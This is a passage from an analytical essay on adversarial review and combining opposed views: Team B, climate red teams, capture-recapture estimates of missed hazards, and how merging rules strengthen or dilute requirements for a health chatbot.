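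The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise two years later in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). It supported outside review in principle and praised the two technical teams, which had exchanged ideas productively with the official analysts. But it found that the choice of members for Pipes's team had "predetermined" the outcome. It also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate eminent outsiders. Pipes describes one of these analysts sitting with his mouth open, unable to answer a question.

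Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a panel meant to find out why earlier estimates had been wrong should naturally consist of people who had disagreed with them. He added that a similar panel in 1962 might have consisted of sceptics about the "missile gap", an earlier and exaggerated Soviet lead. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the quality of the two sides' work without asking which side was right, and Pipes made the same complaint about the press.

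In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff compared the estimates with later evidence. The advisory board had good reason to worry. The official 1964 estimate, for example, predicted 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371.

Garthoff found that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the 1976 estimate were wrong, and that its specific corrections always exaggerated the danger. Team B predicted 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It expected a mobile missile defence system that never appeared. It also saw it as ominous that there was no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, a view that is hard to disprove. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, doubts that even a theoretical ability to strike US missiles first would have brought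 Moscow real political gains.

Moynihan's defence works if Team B's report was a list of possibilities for others to check. A red team assigned to find missed dangers should be free to look only for dangers, but it is a mistake to treat its findings as a balanced estimate of how likely those dangers are. A referee could have asked what evidence would count against each claim, and a further panel could have looked for threats that the official estimate exaggerated. The Senate committee instead recommended broadly representative panels, which would suit an estimate but could make a search for loopholes less aggressive.

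Participants disagree about how much effect Team B had. Pipes says the official analysts came to accept its position on all essential points. Garthoff thinks its direct effect on the estimates was small, and attributes some of the later changes to new evidence.

### A red team for climate science

The physicist Steven Koonin, an energy official in the Obama administration, proposed a public version of the method in the *Wall Street Journal* in April 2017. The climate scientist Judith Curry reproduced and defended the article in *A 'Red Team' Exercise Would Strengthen Climate Science* (2017). In Koonin's proposal, a red team of scientists would criticise a major climate report and a blue team would rebut the criticism. The teams would continue until further exchanges added little, and a commission would then hold hearings on what they still disputed. All the documents would be public.

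Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, took up the idea. In June 2017 he told the board of a coal lobbying group that staff had begun preparing such an exercise, as Plumer and Davenport (2017) reported in the *New York Times*.

Opponents objected that two equal teams would misrepresent the state of the evidence. The World Resources Institute's *Pruitt's "Red Team-Blue Team" Exercise a Bad Fit for EPA Climate Science* cites the finding that 97% of peer-reviewed papers that take a position attribute most recent warming to human activity. Giving the remaining few percent half the seats would suggest to the public that scientists were evenly divided. Scientists quoted by Nonprofit Quarterly called such proposals "dangerous attempts to elevate the status of minority opinions".

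Scientific American's blog article *"Alternative Facts" about Climate Change* added that critics already take part in the normal reviews, and that a similar process three years earlier had left the basic findings intact. E&E News' *Scientists see proposed climate debates as a trap* described a dilemma for researchers. Taking part would give the minority more attention, but refusing might make them seem to be hiding something.

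Koonin replied that nobody could know the result in advance, and that the consensus might emerge stronger. Curry argued that if the consensus was as strong as its supporters believed, they had nothing to lose. *What is red teaming?* (Curry, 2017) also includes an argument from Joseph Majkut of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that a properly run exercise could raise the standing of climate science among Republicans. Pruitt resigned in July 2018 without holding an exercise.

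Curry's reply doesn't really answer the objection about equal standing, because a strong case can hold up in a debate and the audience can still leave thinking that experts are split. But Koonin's best example needs only a well-informed critic and a referee, not two equal teams. The 2014 US National Climate Assessment said that North Atlantic hurricane activity had increased since the early 1980s, but didn't mention comparable decreases in the decades before. The critic could point out the omission, and the referee could check it against the hurricane record, whatever share of climate scientists agreed with the critic on other questions.

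If the referee judges each objection to a list of requirements separately, a red team of two can do its job against a blue team of 20, and neither team's size measures expert opinion. Team sizes matter when organisers count votes, divide up speaking time or present the two sides to the public. In those cases, organisers should publish the share of experts who hold each view alongside the arguments.

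### Language models in the critic's role

A language model can play an opponent at any hour for very little money. Research on simulated users gives some idea of what this might add. In *Elicitron* (2024), Ataei and colleagues had language models imagine many different users, act out their experience of a product and answer interview questions about it. These simulated interviews produced more "latent" needs, meaning needs that people seldom think to mention, than conventional interviews with people.

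Those simulated users were not opponents of the product, and a higher count of needs doesn't show that real users have them. The same doubt applies to a model playing a patients' campaigner or a company's lawyer. It might produce dozens of objections that neither would make, and miss the one that matters most to them. Organisers could test this by giving the same draft to the model and to real members of both camps, then counting the valid objections that only the model found and those that only the people found.

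Nemeth's results may also apply to a program assigned to play a critic. Developers who know it is only playing a role may dismiss it even more easily than they would a colleague doing the same, but they can verify any real loophole it finds.

### When an assigned critic is enough

An assigned critic is good enough when other people can check an objection regardless of who made it. If the instruction "get medical help" allows a chatbot to recommend an appointment next week, the wording is faulty whether a campaigner, a colleague or a language model noticed. Assigned critics are also useful for early drafts, for secret projects and in organisations where everyone already agrees, but they need enough time to do the work properly. In the *Behavioral Scientist* interview "Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making", Nemeth allows that someone who spends days writing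 out why a decision is wrong can come close to authentic dissent.

Organisers need real critics when they don't know what they have overlooked, because an assigned critic usually knows much the same things as the people who wrote the draft. An emergency doctor who has seen patients describe heart attacks as indigestion could add a case that a team of software engineers might never think of. Only real critics can say what their camp would accept, or explain an objection of principle that the assigned critic doesn't share. A company whose own red team approves the chatbot can't claim that patients' groups have approved it.

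It usually makes sense to use assigned critics first, so that real critics don't spend their time on obvious loopholes. The real critics should still see the original draft and the log, including the cases the referee rejected. Otherwise the company's staff will have decided which objections deserve an answer before any outsider has read them.

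## Whether a second camp finds hazards the first one missed

Suppose critics list 40 hazards of a technology, advocates list 25, and 10 hazards appear on both lists. The advocates have added 15 that the critics missed, for a total of 55. The 10 shared hazards also allow a very rough estimate of how many hazards both camps missed.

### Estimating what nobody found

Biologists count animals in a similar way, with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some deer, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably took about 40% of the herd. Here the critics found 10 of the advocates' 25 hazards, which is also 40%. If they found 40% of all the hazards there are, then their list of 40 implies a total of 100:

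total = first list × second list ÷ shared items = 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

On this estimate, 45 hazards are on neither list. The advocates' 15 additions raised coverage from 40% to 55%.

Small changes in the overlap change the total a lot. With 8 shared hazards it would be 125, and with 12 it would be 83. With no shared hazards, the formula would give no answer, because it would divide by zero.

Hazards are also harder to match than deer. One camp may write "loss of human control" where the other writes "the system ignores a shutdown command". If a coder misses five of the ten matches, the estimate doubles to 200. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples have this problem too, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of a computer-checked mathematical proof. A misread sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, so the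 ecologists overestimate the population. If a coder instead treats two different worries about "privacy" as one hazard, the estimate is too low.

### Camps that look in different places

Even with perfect matching, the formula works only if hazards on the critics' list are as likely as other hazards to appear on the advocates' list. This is probably not true when the camps are opposed.

Suppose there are 100 hazards, 50 social and 50 technical. The critics find 30 of the social ones and 10 of the technical ones, while the advocates find 5 social and 20 technical. If the overlap within each kind is due to chance alone, the camps share 3 social hazards and 4 technical ones. The formula then gives an estimate of 40 × 25 ÷ 7, or about 143 hazards.

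Suppose instead that both camps read the same literature, which describes 50 of the 100 hazards. The critics find 30 of those 50 and the advocates find 20, with 12 in common. Of the other 50, the critics find 10 and the advocates find five, with one in common. The estimate falls to 77.

| | Shared | Found by either camp | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Really missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
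| Camps search independently | 10 | 55 | 100 | 45 | 45 |
| Camps look in different places | 7 | 58 | 143 | 85 | 42 |
| Camps read the same literature | 13 | 52 | 77 | 25 | 48 |

In every row, the camps' lists have 40 and 25 items and the true total is 100. An analyst who knew which way of dividing the hazards mattered could correct the error by estimating each kind separately. In the second row, 30 × 5 ÷ 3 gives 50 social hazards and 10 × 20 ÷ 4 gives 50 technical ones.

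Both distortions can be present in a real dispute, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Roytburg and Miller (2025) found in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that over 80% of collaborations among AI safety and AI ethics researchers stay within one of the two fields. That separation could lead the fields to look in different places, which would push an estimate up, although Roytburg and Miller also describe significant overlap in the two fields' themes. Both fields warn about AI, so the finding is weak evidence of how far advocates' reading differs from critics'.

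The overlap between the two camps' lists can't reveal hazards that neither camp could have imagined. If the technology had 100 more such hazards, both lists and the estimate would be the same.

### The method in software inspection

Software engineers have been able to check such estimates. When several people inspect a document for defects, each person's list counts as one capture. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates this use to 1992. The engineers who introduced it tried it on 13 review sessions. Nobody knew how many defects the documents contained, so the engineers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

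*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) compared estimated numbers of defects with the known numbers. The researchers used eight requirements documents that professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected individually. One, for a cash machine, had 17 pages and 29 defects. They formed every possible team of two or more inspectors and estimated the total number of defects from each team's lists.

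The capture-recapture estimates were usually too low. With three inspectors, even the best method had a median error of more than 27%, and Briand and colleagues advise against using capture-recapture with fewer than four. With four or five inspectors, the methods they recommend, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, had median errors of 5% to 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimation. A likely reason is that everyone finds the obvious defects, which increases the overlap between inspectors' findings, as shared reading does.

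Two camps with one list each fall well short of four inspectors. Organisers could ask at least four people from each camp to write lists alone, and then use a method such as the jackknife, which relies on how many hazards only one person found. In its simplest version, for *k* lists:

total = hazards found + (k − 1) ÷ k × hazards found by only one list

For the two lists in the opening example, this gives 55 + ½ × 45, or 77.5, against 100 from the first formula. That gap is a fair indication of how little two lists can establish.

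AI hazards should be harder to estimate than defects in a document. NASA's inspectors all read the same pages, and the defects didn't change while they read, but the hazards of general-purpose AI change because its uses keep changing. A high estimate is therefore a reason to keep looking for hazards, though a low one doesn't give much reason to stop.

### More people or different people

Adding a second camp also adds more people, and extra critics might have found some of the same new hazards. A fair test compares ten critics and ten advocates with 20 critics, rather than with ten.

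Research on software requirements shows that asking more people is worthwhile, but it doesn't compare the hazards found by one camp with those found by another. Soo Ling Lim studied RALIC, an access-control project at University College London that served 30,000 users. Lim started with 22 names and asked people who else had a stake in the system. After four rounds of referrals, the list had grown to 127 names, and the number of roles had risen from 28 to 70, according to R-bloggers' *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics*, which reanalysed the data.

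Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein (2010), in *StakeNet*, surveyed and interviewed 68 people involved in a project. Their referrals uncovered a critical role that the project had overlooked, and the omission significantly affected the project's success. Lim and Finkelstein (2012), in *StakeRare*, then used data from 87 people to test a way of collecting requirements. People rated an initial list, and a program suggested further requirements based on other people's ratings, much as an online shop suggests products. The resulting list was more complete than the one the project had produced by its own method, and took a fraction of the time.

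Researchers can rarely judge completeness in studies of elicitation, but here they could because the project was already finished. Lim had built a reference list of people and requirements from interviews and from documents dating from the project's start until after the system went into service. According to R-bloggers, hindsight bias is a risk, since people who answer after a project ends may mention needs they wouldn't have thought of at the beginning.

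The people in the study had different jobs and interests, but they weren't from opposed camps. R-bloggers gives the example of a card system for doors, where the person running the library wants to control access and a student representative may care about privacy. This supports asking people in different positions, but it doesn't show whether someone who wants the system stopped would add more than another kind of user would.

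Two features of StakeRare would also need to change before it could be used to search for hazards. It recommends what like-minded people chose, so it would mostly show critics the hazards that other critics had named. It should show them the advocates' hazards as well. StakeRare also weights ratings by each person's influence on the project, so a hazard to people with no influence would end up near the bottom of the list.

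### What divided Wikipedia editors talk about

On Wikipedia, very large numbers of people with opposing politics work on the same text. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) examined about 230,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. The study inferred each editor's politics, on a scale from −1 to +1, from how much the editor had written in articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. It measured the polarization of an article's team of editors as the variance of their scores. A program trained on editors' ratings sorted the articles into six grades of quality.

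More polarized teams had better articles on politics, social issues and science, after the researchers allowed for length, number of edits, number of editors and editors' experience. A one-unit rise in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by nearly 19 for politics, and by about two for each of the other subjects.

The figure of 19 is less impressive than it sounds. On a scale from −1 to +1, the largest possible variance is one, which occurs when half the team is at each extreme. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the regression used the unscaled measure, as its description implies, a rise of 0.04 would improve the odds by about 12%.

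A team that produces better work doesn't necessarily cover more topics, either. Shi and colleagues compared the discussion pages of the most and least polarized thirds of teams. The most polarized teams used a 23.4% wider range of words but covered a 5.6% narrower range of topics. They debated more, with less abuse, and concentrated on what divided them.

Bringing critics and advocates together too early could leave hazards off the list. They might produce an excellent account of whether AI will escape human control but never mention a mundane failure that nobody disputes. If each camp writes its own list before they meet, their argument can't keep those failures off the lists.

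The study was observational and editors chose whom to work with, so people who tolerate opponents may just be better editors. Wikipedia's editors also had reasons to cooperate that critics and advocates of AI may lack, including enforceable rules, moderators, and a single article that everyone had to share. Editors who argued alone against a like-minded group reported more bitter conflicts, which often ended in bans. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a qualitative study of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also treats political differences among Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength.

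### Information that only one person has

Schulz-Hardt's hiring experiment comes closer to measuring coverage, because the researchers counted how much of the available information each group mentioned. Groups of three students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, each described by ten attributes. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad.

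Each student saw only some of the information about the candidates. On every student's sheet, the best candidate had three good points and three bad, while each of the others had four good and two bad, so the best candidate looked like the worst. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues then grouped the students by the candidates they favoured.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
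| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and nobody favoured the best | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member favoured the best | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |

Groups whose members disagreed mentioned 71% of the information, compared with 54% for groups whose members agreed, and talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15. In one group that agreed, members mentioned none of the information. They stated their preferences and chose the option they all already favoured.

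Disagreement helped, but the groups still left 29% of the information unmentioned. The students had to memorise their sheets and hand them back, so they had probably forgotten some of it. If they had passed the sheets round the table, they would have had all the information, like the 19 groups that all chose correctly. This is another reason to exchange written lists of hazards before any discussion.

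Disagreement isn't certain to help every time. In the 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus that began this line of research, groups meant to disagree found the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think that giving people different information hadn't reliably produced different preferences, so they sorted students by the preferences they actually held.

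The students also had good reason to share information. They knew that a correct answer existed, and choosing it would enter them all in a draw for music vouchers. A company, however, may fear a lawsuit if it admits to a hazard, and a campaign group may not want to publicise a danger that distracts from its main demand.

If one camp withholds hazards, the combined list can look more complete than it is. In the opening example, the advocates had 15 hazards that the critics had missed. Suppose they withhold ten of those and submit only the other five, along with the ten hazards that both camps found. The combined list shrinks from 55 hazards to 45, but the estimated total falls from 100 to 60 (40 × 15 ÷ 10), so apparent coverage rises from 55% to 75%. Admitting only to what opponents already know is an obvious strategy for a cautious lawyer, so organisers can't safely treat a large overlap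 as evidence that the search is nearly complete.

### Comparing AI risk lists with recorded harms

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) offers more direct evidence about AI because it compares the risks that developers and researchers describe with harms reported in the news. Developers and researchers don't correspond exactly to advocates and critics, but the two groups do identify different risks.

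Of the risks developers named, 37% concerned a system's capabilities and failures, and over 44% concerned discrimination or toxic content. These categories made up 24% and 27% of recorded harms. The remaining categories made up about half of recorded harms but less than a fifth of the risks developers named. Researchers focused more on socioeconomic and environmental harms, which made up 18% of the risks they named and 4% of recorded harms.

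News reports are a third list of hazards, and they have gaps too. A newspaper can easily report a chatbot's racist reply, but it is more likely to miss a gradual fall in wages, which has no date and often no single cause. News reports therefore don't show that researchers worry too much about the economy and the environment.

The percentages also show where each group directs its attention, not what it missed. A group could devote 1% of its list to fraud and still name every kind of fraud. Measuring what each group added would require matching individual risks across the lists and counting those that appear on only one. Both groups would also need to have the same number of people or documents.

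Critics and advocates are likely to miss some of the same hazards. In one recorded incident, a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers. Neither camp would probably have described that accident in its writings, though a warehouse worker might have thought of it. Similarly, the hospital staff studied by Shebl and colleagues came from several professions but still did not include omitted doses in their lists.

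### People in neither camp

The people AI harms often neither make nor use the system. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that 39% of incidents harmed members of the public going about activities they couldn't reasonably avoid, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. Users suffered harm in 35% of incidents and vulnerable people in 34%. (One incident can harm several groups.)

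*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found a similar pattern for systems that produce text, images or other content. The most common category was harm to people's autonomy, and all but one of these cases harmed a person or organisation other than the system's user. The groups that tended to suffer harm weren't necessarily the ones people expect to benefit.

Critics may speak for these groups, but they may not know what happened to them or may choose the cases that best support a ban. Organisers could adapt Lim's referrals to reach the people themselves, starting with those named in incident reports and asking each of them who else the system affected. If they started with well-known critics and advocates, the referrals might never reach anyone outside their existing circles.

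The wording of the questions also affects who can answer them. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) notes that members of the public may lack the vocabulary and knowledge to report AI harms. A questionnaire that asks for "hazards" will favour people who write about hazards for a living. Someone wrongly stopped by an automated border check can still explain what the machine did, how long it took to find a human official and what they lost because of the delay. A coder can then identify the hazard in that account.

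Incident reports can't show who a future system will harm, so organisers still have to rely on forecasts. They could ask people in the occupations and places where developers plan to use the system how its failure would affect them.

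## How merging rules strengthen or weaken a list of requirements

After two camps combine their lists of hazards, someone still has to decide how strict each requirement will be. Suppose critics and advocates of the health chatbot agree on four subjects for requirements but disagree on how strict to be. Each camp scores every subject from 0 to 3. A 0 means no requirement, a 1 means the company must report what it does, and a 2 means it must meet a stated standard. A 3 means nobody may run the chatbot until an outside body confirms that it meets the standard.

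| Requirement | Critics | Advocates | Stronger demand | What both accept | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse checks advice on dangerous symptoms | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The company runs a clinical trial before release | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| The company protects patients' records | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| The chatbot answers within ten seconds | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **9** | **6** | **11** | **4** | **7.5** |

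Taking the stronger demand on each point gives a total of 11, more than either camp wanted, because the advocates are stricter than the critics about records and speed. Taking only what both camps accept gives 4, less than either wanted, and taking the midpoint between the two demands gives 7.5.

The strongest and weakest lists are 7 points apart, which is the sum of the camps' disagreements (2 + 3 + 1 + 1). The choice of rule matters more when the camps disagree more, and if they agreed on everything, all three rules would produce the same list.

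These totals treat a point as worth the same in every row, which is doubtful. Moving from 0 to 1 on clinical trials might save far more lives than moving from 2 to 3 on records. A higher total also isn't always better, because requirements take time and money, and some conflict. For example, a nurse can't check an answer if it has to be delivered within ten seconds.

### Taking the stronger demand

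A union rule includes every requirement that either camp proposes and, where two requirements overlap, keeps the stricter one. This rule protects best against dilution because neither camp can remove or weaken the other's demands.

Always taking the stricter version also rewards exaggeration. A camp that knows the stricter version will win has good reason to ask for a 3 on everything. If either camp does, the total rises to 12 and nobody learns what that camp really wanted. The list can also contain demands that nobody could meet together, such as the nurse check and the ten-second answer, so somebody has to resolve the conflicts afterwards. That person can then remove requirements, which the rule didn't allow the camps to do, and should at least give a public reason for each removal.

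### Unanimous consent depends on the starting point

If the rule is unanimous consent, nothing changes unless both camps agree. If no requirements exist yet, the camp that wants less on each subject can hold the list's total down to 4. The total reaches 4 only if the stricter camp prefers a weak requirement to none. Some critics might veto a token nurse check because it would make an unsafe chatbot look safe, and the total would fall below 4.

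The same rule has the opposite effect when strict requirements are already in force. If the law already set all four at the stronger level, one camp or the other would veto every attempt to loosen them, and the total would stay at 11. A veto favours whoever prefers the current rules. For a new technology with few rules, that is usually the advocates, as in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where decisions require consensus.

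To protect a list of requirements, drafters could start with every demand made by either critics or advocates and remove one only if both camps consent. The advocates would have to agree to that procedure first.

### Majority votes can contradict each other

When each camp votes as a block, the larger one wins every vote. The list totals 9 with a majority of critics and 6 with a majority of advocates, so one person changing sides could move the total by three points. The winners also discard the losers' stricter demands. For example, a majority of critics would cut the protection of records from 3 to 2, even though the advocates would gladly accept more.

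Majority voting can also produce an inconsistent list. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

| | Serious danger? | Guard would work? | Bearable loss? | Buy the guard? |
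|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other, even though each worker's answers are consistent. The workers vote two to one to accept each reason for buying the guard, but they vote unanimously against buying it. A committee that voted separately on a hazard, a remedy and a requirement could publish the same kind of contradiction.

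List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure must handle any combination of individually rational views, treat everyone equally and decide every claim by the same rule, based only on people's views on that claim. No such procedure can guarantee group judgments that settle every claim, contain no contradiction and include everything that follows from them.

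A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these conditions. If the workers voted only on the three reasons and let the decision follow, they would buy a guard that all three oppose. If they voted only on the purchase, they would not buy it. Whoever chooses what they vote on therefore decides how strong the result is.

A higher threshold also prevents contradictions. With *k* linked claims, the group accepts a claim only if more than (*k* − 1) ÷ *k* of its members support it. The workers have four claims, so they need more than three quarters, which in a group of three means everyone. They would then reject the guard without endorsing any reason for doing so. With ten linked claims, the threshold would be over 90%, and a divided group would leave most of the claims undecided. List and Pettit warn that in most situations a group that needs significant agreement before it can act would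 be in "a state of suspended animation".

Majority votes stay consistent when an odd number of people can line up so that, on every claim, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The majority then agrees with the middle person on every claim. Two firm camps with a few moderates between them may fit this pattern. Contradictions are more likely when disagreements cut across the camps, for example when some critics doubt the remedy and others doubt the hazard.

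### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

The three workers agree not to buy the guard, but each has a different reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such outcomes "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name. People might support a law protecting an endangered plant because they think humans owe something to nature, because other species depend on the plant, or because it might yield a medicine. They don't have to settle which reason is right or give up a deeply held belief.

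Critics and advocates could agree on the nurse check for different reasons. The critics might think that only a person should take responsibility for telling someone that their symptoms are harmless, while the advocates might think that nurses currently make fewer mistakes than the chatbot.

This agreement lasts until the two reasons support different decisions. If a trial shows that the chatbot now makes fewer mistakes than nurses, the advocates will want to drop the check and the critics won't. The two sides could also disagree about a borderline case, such as a nurse who approves 200 answers an hour. The advocates may be satisfied if the error rate stays low, while the critics may feel that nobody is really taking responsibility.

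The camps can support a rule for different reasons, but drafters should ask each camp what would make it withdraw its support. They can then specify who may change the rule and on what evidence. Otherwise, the camps may discover years later that they had agreed to different things.

### Trading one requirement for another

The software engineer Barry Boehm based the WinWin negotiation method on his Theory W, which *Requirements Negotiation Using Multi-Criteria Preference* sums up as "Make everyone a winner". Participants first list their "win conditions", or what each of them wants from the system. They record any conflict between these conditions as an issue, propose options for resolving it, and turn the options they accept into agreements.

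Requiring a nurse to check the chatbot's answers would conflict with requiring an answer within ten seconds. One option is for the chatbot to send any ambulance advice immediately and for a nurse to read the conversation straight afterwards. Critics and advocates could both accept this without giving up much.

The two sides could also trade across issues. Suppose the critics care most about the nurse check and the advocates care most about avoiding a clinical trial. The advocates accept the check at 3, the critics drop the trial, and both accept the stricter positions on records and speed. The total is 3 + 0 + 3 + 2 = 8, slightly more than splitting the difference would give. Trading also avoids half-measures, since a trial with half the necessary patients might reveal nothing useful.

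These requirements protect people from different things. A nurse might miss an error that a trial would have exposed, and better security for medical records does not help a patient who dies from that error. Patients may not take part in the negotiation. A camp can also invent demands so that it has something to concede.

Kukreja's *Diverse Stakeholder Convergence* (2018) sets out eight steps for a WinWin negotiation. In one, participants write a glossary of key terms, which makes it harder to weaken a clause later by redefining a word. In another, they rank win conditions by business value and ease of realisation. This step is riskier for safety because a costly safeguard against a rare but fatal error would probably rank low on both. For safety requirements, organisers could replace business value with the harm prevented.

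Boehm's method was meant for people who all want a working system, such as its users, customers and developers. A critic who wants nobody to build the chatbot has a win condition the others can't grant. They can still negotiate what should happen if the company builds it anyway, provided that nobody treats the critic's agreement as consent to the product.

### Recording dissent

A list that records dissent works like the separate statements in an adversarial collaboration. The entry for the nurse check would include each camp's position and reasons, with critics wanting it at 3 and advocates at 1.

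Nobody can enforce such an entry, however. A company told to follow the list could adopt the advocates' version and truthfully claim it had met one of the published positions. Some other body, such as a regulator or a legislature, has to choose between the versions. It may be right to leave the decision to that body, since it can answer to the public in a way the two camps can't. But if it never decides, the list has no more effect than having no requirement.

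### How a clause loses strength

A clause for the chatbot could be weakened in the same five ways as the garage door rule. Suppose the original clause is "Before release, the company must show that the chatbot tells users to call an ambulance in at least 99% of test conversations describing a heart attack."

| Form of dilution | Clause afterwards | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | No clause | The company doesn't have to test at all |
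| Vaguer wording | "Before release, the company must show that the chatbot responds appropriately to heart attacks." | No test result clearly counts as a failure |
| Narrower scope | The same clause, but only for conversations "in which the user mentions chest pain" | A user who describes a heavy arm has no protection |
| Lower threshold | The same clause, with "at least 90%" | The company may release a chatbot that fails ten times as often |
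| Delay | "Within three years of release, the company must show…" | People may use an untested chatbot for three years |

Lowering the threshold from 99% to 90% raises the number of permitted failures from 10 to 100 in every 1,000 conversations. Engineers who work on dangerous machinery make such changes obvious by using "safety integrity levels", where each step down allows ten times as many failures. At level 2, a safety function may fail in 0.1% to 1% of the cases where it is needed, and at level 1 in 1% to 10%.

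Vaguer wording is harder to spot because it can make a clause more popular. The scoring guide for *Agora* (2026), a tool for practising how to find consensus, tells evaluators to judge a statement's quality separately from its support. It warns that "the wage should be fair" may be popular but score badly, while a detailed proposal may be unpopular but score well. The guide doesn't show how often negotiators choose vague wording. A useful check is to ask both camps to name a product that would fail the clause. If they can't, or if they name different ones, the clause is too vague.

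A clause can also lose its meaning even if its wording stays the same. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", or borrowing terms from safety engineering and giving them weaker meanings. Traditionally, a safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The acceptable level of risk is set first, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set that level instead. They also criticise developers for promising that models won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number.

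The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity it means staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and withstand it, but AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful answers. A law that required "a safety case and red-teaming" might therefore demand much less than a safety engineer would expect.

Khlaaf and West cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk that people normally accept in daily life. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should measure a risk but leave society to decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West fear that AI developers are now both measuring the risk and deciding how much is acceptable, and that low standards for military AI could spread to policing, energy and other civilian uses.

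Their paper is an argument about definitions and does not measure whether any system became more dangerous. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on acceptable risk levels for AI, so the thresholds they consider weakened are those for other weapons and safety-critical systems. Developers could reply that the older methods assume a specific use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. Khlaaf and West think this is why nobody can certify such a model as safe in general, and that each use needs its own threshold. Their warning applies to any text that developers help to write, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Drafters can guard against weakened thresholds by defining each technical term in the text and stating who sets the acceptable level of risk.

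### Understatement in climate assessments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, offers some evidence that consensus can weaken alarming conclusions. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared the IPCC's projections with later observations and found that it had underestimated several changes. In 2001, for example, it projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but the actual rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 mm a year.

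The IPCC's 2007 report shows how this can happen. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models predicted, and the scientists writing the report disagreed about the ice sheet's future. They could have used the models with a warning, published several rough estimates, or described their figure as a probable lower limit. Instead, they assumed that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant, and projected a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The report mentioned this limitation. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. An engineer who planned a sea wall for the top of the IPCC's range would have allowed for less than a third of a two-metre rise.

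Brysse and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to scientists' professional restraint, which makes them demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one. Fear of ridicule has the same effect. In 1992 NASA warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, and newspapers accused it of crying wolf when a warm late winter prevented one. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the ones the IPCC published.

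Climate scientists' predictions have not all been underestimates. Brysse and colleagues also cite an analysis by Roger Pielke Jr., who found that the IPCC's first report had predicted too much warming and sea-level rise, and that its next three were about right on temperature. Climate researcher Alexis Berg, writing on the fact-checking site Science Feedback, rejected a newspaper article's claim that climate scientists had completely underestimated the pace of change. He said their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. Berg was responding to the newspaper, not to Brysse and colleagues, who make a narrower claim.

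The study also cannot isolate the effect of consensus, because nobody asked the same scientists to write a second report under a different rule. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger in groups than in individuals and call for more research on this. A group that discourages dramatic claims may also prevent some false alarms, like NASA's. But the 2007 report resembles dilution by deletion. Its authors could not agree on a number for rapid ice loss, so they left it out, and many of them may have been more worried than the published range suggested. Printing the higher estimates as a dissent would have kept them visible.

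### Group statements written by AI

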